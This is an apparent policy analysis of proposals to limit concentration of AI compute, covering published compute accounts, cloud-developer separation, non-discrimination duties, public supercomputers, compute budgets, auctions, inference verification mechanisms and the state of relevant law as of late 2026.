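Forethought's rule that no team should be far ahead of "anyone else" in AI research is more ambitious. Read literally, it covers the auditors too. If the largest team used 10% of a company's compute, giving the same amount to each of five auditing bodies would take half the company's compute. A company would more likely apply the rule only among its own teams. That would stop one executive from secretly getting far ahead of colleagues, but it wouldn't reduce the company's lead over outsiders.

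A cheaper option is for companies to publish accounts of their compute use. Forethought wants them to give the public a redacted version of the usage records that trusted outsiders would see. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes a standard breakdown of this use that separates the stages of training from experiments, internal inference and service to customers. It rates the feasibility as moderate to high, because companies probably already track their compute closely to control costs and plan ahead. The main difficulty is deciding which category each use belongs in.

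The ratio of internal to external inference would be especially informative. If a company's internal use grows from 10 units to 30 while its customers' use grows from 40 to 120, the company has tripled its inference without changing how it divides it. If internal use grows from 10 to 60 while customers' use grows only from 40 to 60, the company is keeping a much larger share for itself, perhaps to automate its research. Legislators could respond to that shift before a new model appeared. But a plot that used a thousandth of the company's compute would not show up in the totals, and publishing the accounts would not oblige the company to change anything.

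### Separating clouds from model developers

*How to Regulate the Cloud* (Ramzanali, 2025) proposes separating cloud companies from AI. A company that rents out computing infrastructure could not also own AI models, or applications that depend on that infrastructure. The separated companies could not share staff or board members. The paper uses a 1906 railroad law as a precedent. A railroad that owns coal mines can carry its own coal first and leave a competitor's waiting, so Congress passed the law to separate the two businesses.

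Jai Vipra and Sarah Myers West make a similar proposal in the AI Now Institute's *Computational Power and AI* (2023). They argue that cloud companies with their own models have a strong incentive to favour those models over their customers'. Separating the two businesses would remove that incentive and make it clearer which company is responsible for a model's safety.

Ramzanali's version exempts private clouds, in which companies use their own computing infrastructure. He acknowledges that Meta, which builds data centers for its own AI, would be exempt. The exemption would also help Google, which could give up its cloud business, keep the rest of its chips, and still have about an eighth of the world's AI compute for its own use. A company could also avoid the rule if it stopped renting out chips, which is the opposite of what critics of concentration want.

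Separation also does little to constrain a laboratory that rents chips from others, as OpenAI does. Separate cloud companies might be less able to favour their own models, but they could still sell most of their capacity to one very large customer.

### Duties to serve everyone

Goodman would let the owners keep their data centers but restrict how they treat customers. She proposes some combination of non-discrimination, interconnection and common-carrier duties, like those that require railroads and telephone companies to serve the public. She draws on Ithiel de Sola Pool's *Technologies of Freedom*, a 1984 book that accepted that regulating infrastructure might be necessary for its users' freedom. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) similarly argues that a gatekeeper to computing power can determine which models compete and which start-ups grow.

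Ramzanali turns this into detailed rules. Cloud companies would have to offer similar customers the same access, prices and quality of service. They could no longer give discounts to customers who promise to spend more, or reserve scarce chips for favoured customers, and they would have to publish their policies on pricing and priority. Small customers would gain because they would pay the same price per chip as large ones. But his rules cover infrastructure, so OpenAI's exclusive contract with Jane Street for its fastest model might fall outside them.

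A duty to serve everyone is also difficult to apply when compute is scarce. Suppose a cloud company has 1,000 chips to rent, ten customers want 100 each and one wants 4,000. If the company gives everyone a fifth of what they asked for, the small customers get 20 chips each and the large one gets 800. The company has treated them all alike, but the large customer has forty times as many chips as each of the others. The method also gives every customer a reason to ask for more than they need next time. A non-discrimination rule can stop the company from favouring or punishing particular customers, but those with more money can still get far more compute.

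### Public data centers and compute allowances

A government can instead supply compute itself. France opened its Jean Zay supercomputer in 2019, and a large international group of researchers used it to train the language model BLOOM. In 2023 Britain announced £900 million for a supercomputer for AI research. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) gives a reason for such spending: researchers without industrial-scale compute may be unable to reproduce or challenge claims about the leading systems, even if they have academic freedom on paper. AI Now Institute's *Establish Public Benefit Conditions on All Federal Investment in AI* calls on the US government to stop subsidising AI companies and help shape public infrastructure that private industry has no incentive to build.

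At the usual market price Patel gives, 100 megawatts of chips would cost a government $1 billion to $1.5 billion a year. That capacity is about a twentieth of what Anthropic had at the start of 2026, so a public body could not use it to compete with the company. It would be ample for checking the company's work, since the auditor in the earlier example had only a thousandth of the developer's compute.

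The government would need to own the chips, or at least have a lease that would be hard to cancel, because a public auditor that rents from the company it audits isn't very independent. Vipra and West warned that the National AI Research Resource, an American plan for shared research computing, would probably have to rent from one of the large cloud companies because chips were so scarce.

Lawmakers could also attach a compute allowance to mandated access. Transluce already gets one from OpenAI, though the amount is not public. A law could set the allowance as a fixed number of tokens or as a share of what the developer uses internally. A fixed number soon becomes too small. If the developer quadruples its internal use every year, an allowance that starts at 1% of that use falls to about 0.02% in three years. A share grows with the developer's use, but the law has to state whether it applies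 to each outsider or to all of them together. One percent each for twenty auditors and legislative committees would total a fifth of the developer's internal use.

In *Three Observations* (2025), Sam Altman said he was open to giving everyone on Earth a "compute budget" so that they could use a lot of AI, though he thought that making AI as cheap as possible might achieve the same end. If governments reserved half of the 16 million H100 equivalents that were running at the end of 2025, and each chip ran 30 copies of a model, 240 million copies could run at once. Shared equally among about 8 billion people, that would give each person roughly 43 minutes a day with one copy.

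Forty-three minutes a day would help a person with a tax problem but give them little power on their own. A trade union with a million members could pool their budgets and run 30,000 copies around the clock, enough for a serious legal or political campaign. But a company that had owned a tenth of the world's chips and kept half of them could still run 24 million copies.

A compute budget also needs a rule on whether people can sell their shares. If they can, many who need money will sell, as many Russians did with their privatisation vouchers in the 1990s, and the compute will end up with whoever can pay for it. A ban on sales would keep the shares equal but waste any compute that people don't use. Letting people donate their compute but not sell it might be a reasonable compromise, though secret payments would be hard to detect.

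### Zuckerberg's auction

Meta plans to sell compute beyond its free allowance through a "dynamic auction mechanism". Zuckerberg says this will guarantee everyone the lowest possible price and direct capacity to whatever people collectively find most valuable. The auction has advantages, since nobody at Meta would have to judge whose request deserved the chips, and a small customer would pay the same price as a large one.

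Suppose a tenant and a landlord are in a legal dispute, and Meta has 1,000 hours of a copy's time to sell. The tenant can spend $100 and the landlord $9,900, and both are willing to spend it all. The price that sells exactly 1,000 hours is:

price = total budgets ÷ hours for sale = $10,000 ÷ 1,000 = $10 an hour

The tenant gets 10 hours and the landlord gets 990. Both pay the same hourly price, so their shares of compute are as unequal as their budgets. The landlord can also weaken the tenant just by bidding more. If it doubles its budget, the hourly price rises to $19.90 and the tenant gets only about five hours.

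A large enough free allowance reduces the gap. In the table, both sides get the same number of free hours out of the 1,000 and bid for the rest. The last column gives the tenant's chance of winning, assuming that chance equals the tenant's share of the hours (Tullock's formula with r = 1).

| Free hours for each side | Auction price per hour | Tenant's total hours | Landlord's total hours | Tenant's chance of winning |
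|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10.00 | 10 | 990 | 1% |
| 10 | $10.20 | 20 | 980 | 2% |
| 250 | $20.00 | 255 | 745 | 26% |
| 450 | $100.00 | 451 | 549 | 45% |

Meta would have to give away most of the compute for the tenant to have a fair chance. Zuckerberg hasn't said how large the free allowance will be, but a company that wants to earn money from its auction is unlikely to give away 90% of what it could sell.

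An auction finds what people collectively value most only if dollars measure value. An extra hour of compute might save the tenant's home, but the tenant can't bid more than $100. The auction also covers only the compute that Meta chooses to sell. When Meta uses its own chips, it gives up the revenue from selling that time, but it doesn't have to outbid anyone.

An auction could treat people much more equally if they bid with credits instead of money. American food banks have bid for donated food this way since 2005, using a currency that the charity Feeding America gives out according to need. Combined with Altman's compute budget, such an auction would let people save their credits for the week of a court case, while the price would discourage everyone from using the chips at the same hour.

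*AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes another market, in which a regulator would cap the total computation used to deploy AI and companies would trade permits. The proposal aims to reduce emissions and to let academics and small companies profit from efficiency. The richest companies could still buy most of the permits, so to limit inequality the regulator would also have to cap how many one owner may hold.

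### Measuring and verifying inference

To limit an owner's inference compute, a regulator must know how much the owner runs and on whose behalf. If the limit depends on purpose, as a cap on political work would, the regulator must also know what the copies of the model are doing. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* argues that authorities can detect, count and withhold compute, and that only a few companies supply the most advanced chips. But these features help a regulator find chips more than they help it learn what the chips are being used for.

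*Beyond Training* assesses twenty ways to monitor, verify or control inference. It rates fifteen as deployable now, two as near-term, two as needing research and one as speculative. The table lists those most relevant to limiting the quantity of inference.

| Mechanism | How it could support a limit | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Counting the tokens in each request | Adds up each account's use | Deployable |
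| Checking account holders' identities | Links several accounts to one owner | Deployable |
| Recording the region that serves a request | Helps add up use across sites | Deployable |
| Limiting each account's rate of use | Keeps an account within a quota | Deployable |
| Running the model in a sealed area of the hardware | Proves which model ran and that nobody altered it | Near-term, 2 to 3 years |
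| Attaching a hardware certificate to each output | Links the output to a model and an input | Needs research, 5 to 10 years |
| Proving a computation mathematically without revealing the model | Lets an outsider check secret work | Needs research, 5 to 10 years |
| Metering the electricity each request uses | Could check token counts against power use | Speculative |

"Deployable" means that a major provider already sells the underlying technology, not that it is ready to enforce a law. One person assigned the ratings. A second rater checked seven of them, agreed on five and rated the other two one step more cautiously.

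The ratings also assume a cooperative operator. Providers count tokens to bill customers and limit rates to keep any customer from overloading the system, but a cap on internal use would apply to the provider itself, which does the measuring. *Beyond Training* finds nine of the twenty mechanisms adequate against an uncooperative operator with few resources, two against one with moderate resources and none against a state. Those two are the sealed hardware and a method of signing a model's requests to other software, and neither measures how much inference the operator runs in total.

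An inspector could estimate internal use by subtraction. Suppose a company's chips can do 1,000 units of work in a month, its customers confirm using 300, and training records account for another 450. The remaining 250 units are either internal use or idle time. To hide internal use, the company would have to conceal chips, invent customers or exaggerate its training. But a 10% error in the inspector's estimate of capacity would be 100 units, too large to enforce a cap of 50 units on internal use. The company could also claim that its chips had run inefficiently, an excuse that Ellis-Mohr and his co-authors foresee developers using to stay under training thresholds.

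Aguirre proposes building limits on inference into the chips themselves. A regulator could license a chip to do a certain amount of inference, after which the chip would stop until the regulator renewed the licence. Other controls could limit a chip's speed, check its location or allow it to connect only to approved chips. He argues that the most advanced chips already have the hardware features needed for a first version, and that only a few large companies would have to cooperate. Chips already in use would be a problem for years if their owners refused to install the controls.

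Inference is also harder to find than training. A large training run works best with its chips in one place, where they need a great deal of electricity, whereas inference is much easier to spread between locations, as Ord points out. A law requiring inspection of any site with more than 10,000 chips would cover an owner with 100,000 chips in one building but not an owner with 1,000 chips at each of 100 sites, even though both could run the same number of copies. The regulator would therefore have to add up chips by owner and user, across cloud companies and national borders. Identity checks help, but a company can make the total hard to calculate by renting through several subsidiaries. Even the regional records that providers keep show where a request went but not which chip processed it.

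### Objections and replies

Caps can prevent useful work. If OpenAI had been limited to 1,000 agents, it might not have found its Navier–Stokes proof, and a company that reached its cap halfway through a search for a new drug would have to stop. A limit on internal use needn't leave chips idle while demand exceeds supply, as it did in the spring of 2026, because the owner can rent the excess to others. But the renters may do less valuable work with the chips, and a single large project is hard to run on capacity split among many tenants. Limits on particular uses, such as election campaigns, would prevent less useful work but require much closer inspection.

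Efficiency gains also weaken any fixed limit. *Beyond Training* estimates that the training compute needed for a given level of ability falls roughly threefold a year. If inference improved at the same rate, Aguirre's rate limit would allow 27 times as much work after three years. He accepts that regulators might have to lower his limits, and that faster hardware would make them apply to smaller and smaller clusters. A limit on each owner's share of compute holds up better, because improvements that everyone shares leave the ratios unchanged. But it fails if one company discovers a much more efficient method and keeps it secret, a danger Zuckerberg describes in his example of a self-improving system. A regulator would then have to measure the work done as well as the chips used.

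Foreign rivals may refuse limits. If the United States capped its total inference compute and China did not, American companies would fall behind with no gain in safety. Aguirre therefore wants an agreement that includes at least those two countries. It would need verification, but no mechanism in the taxonomy is adequate against a state that runs its own data centers. This objection applies less to rules that only divide compute within a country, because the country keeps all its chips. Several smaller owners might still be slower to combine their compute in an emergency, and a government that feared losing a race would be tempted to merge them.

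The most serious worry is that the enforcing agency, which could stop any chip by withholding a licence, would have power over every company, newspaper and opposition party that depends on AI. The US government's order to Anthropic in June 2026 showed how quickly the government could act. A president with control over chip licences could do the same to critics while exempting the government's own data centers, which would give the government the kind of dominance over others' compute that the cap was meant to prevent.

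Legislators could split the authority to cut off an owner, for example by requiring the consent of five out of nine bodies, including courts and the opposition, so that a president could not do it alone. This would also make it slower to stop a company that was breaking the law, perhaps too slow if its AI was improving quickly. If chips stop when a licence expires, five bodies could shut an owner down by failing to agree on a renewal. If chips keep running, an owner could evade the cap by delaying the decision. Published accounts and separation rules don't require a way to shut off chips, so they create less of this danger.

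Privacy also favors limiting the quantity of compute over limiting its purpose. *Beyond Training* compares monitoring individual requests to surveillance of communications. A regulator can enforce a limit on quantity by counting tokens without reading them, but a limit on purpose requires someone to read what people ask their models to do. Such monitoring is easiest to defend for a very large company's internal use, because the company has a weaker claim to privacy than its customers and can do far more harm.

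### What exists in law

By late 2026, few of these proposals had become law. The AI Act covers systems that a company uses only internally, with narrow exceptions, but *Beyond Training* finds that nobody has worked out what this requires for inference. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but does not limit that use. It also set up a consortium to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute.

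Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has required cloud companies to make it easier for customers to switch providers. In the United States, Ramzanali describes several bills that would have separated large digital platforms from conflicting businesses or required them to treat users equally, but Congress had passed none of them when he wrote in September 2025. Goodman was still calling for common-carrier duties on compute in August 2026. Warner's bill would give the government access to models without requiring its approval before release. Forethought's rule about teams, Altman's compute budget and Zuckerberg's auction are ideas or company plans that no statute requires.

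Governments have adopted public supercomputers more often than any other proposal, though on a small scale compared with the leading laboratories. American export controls on advanced chips are the strictest legal limits on who may have inference compute. They restrict what foreign buyers can get but do not limit how many chips an American company may own or how many copies of a model it may run for itself.
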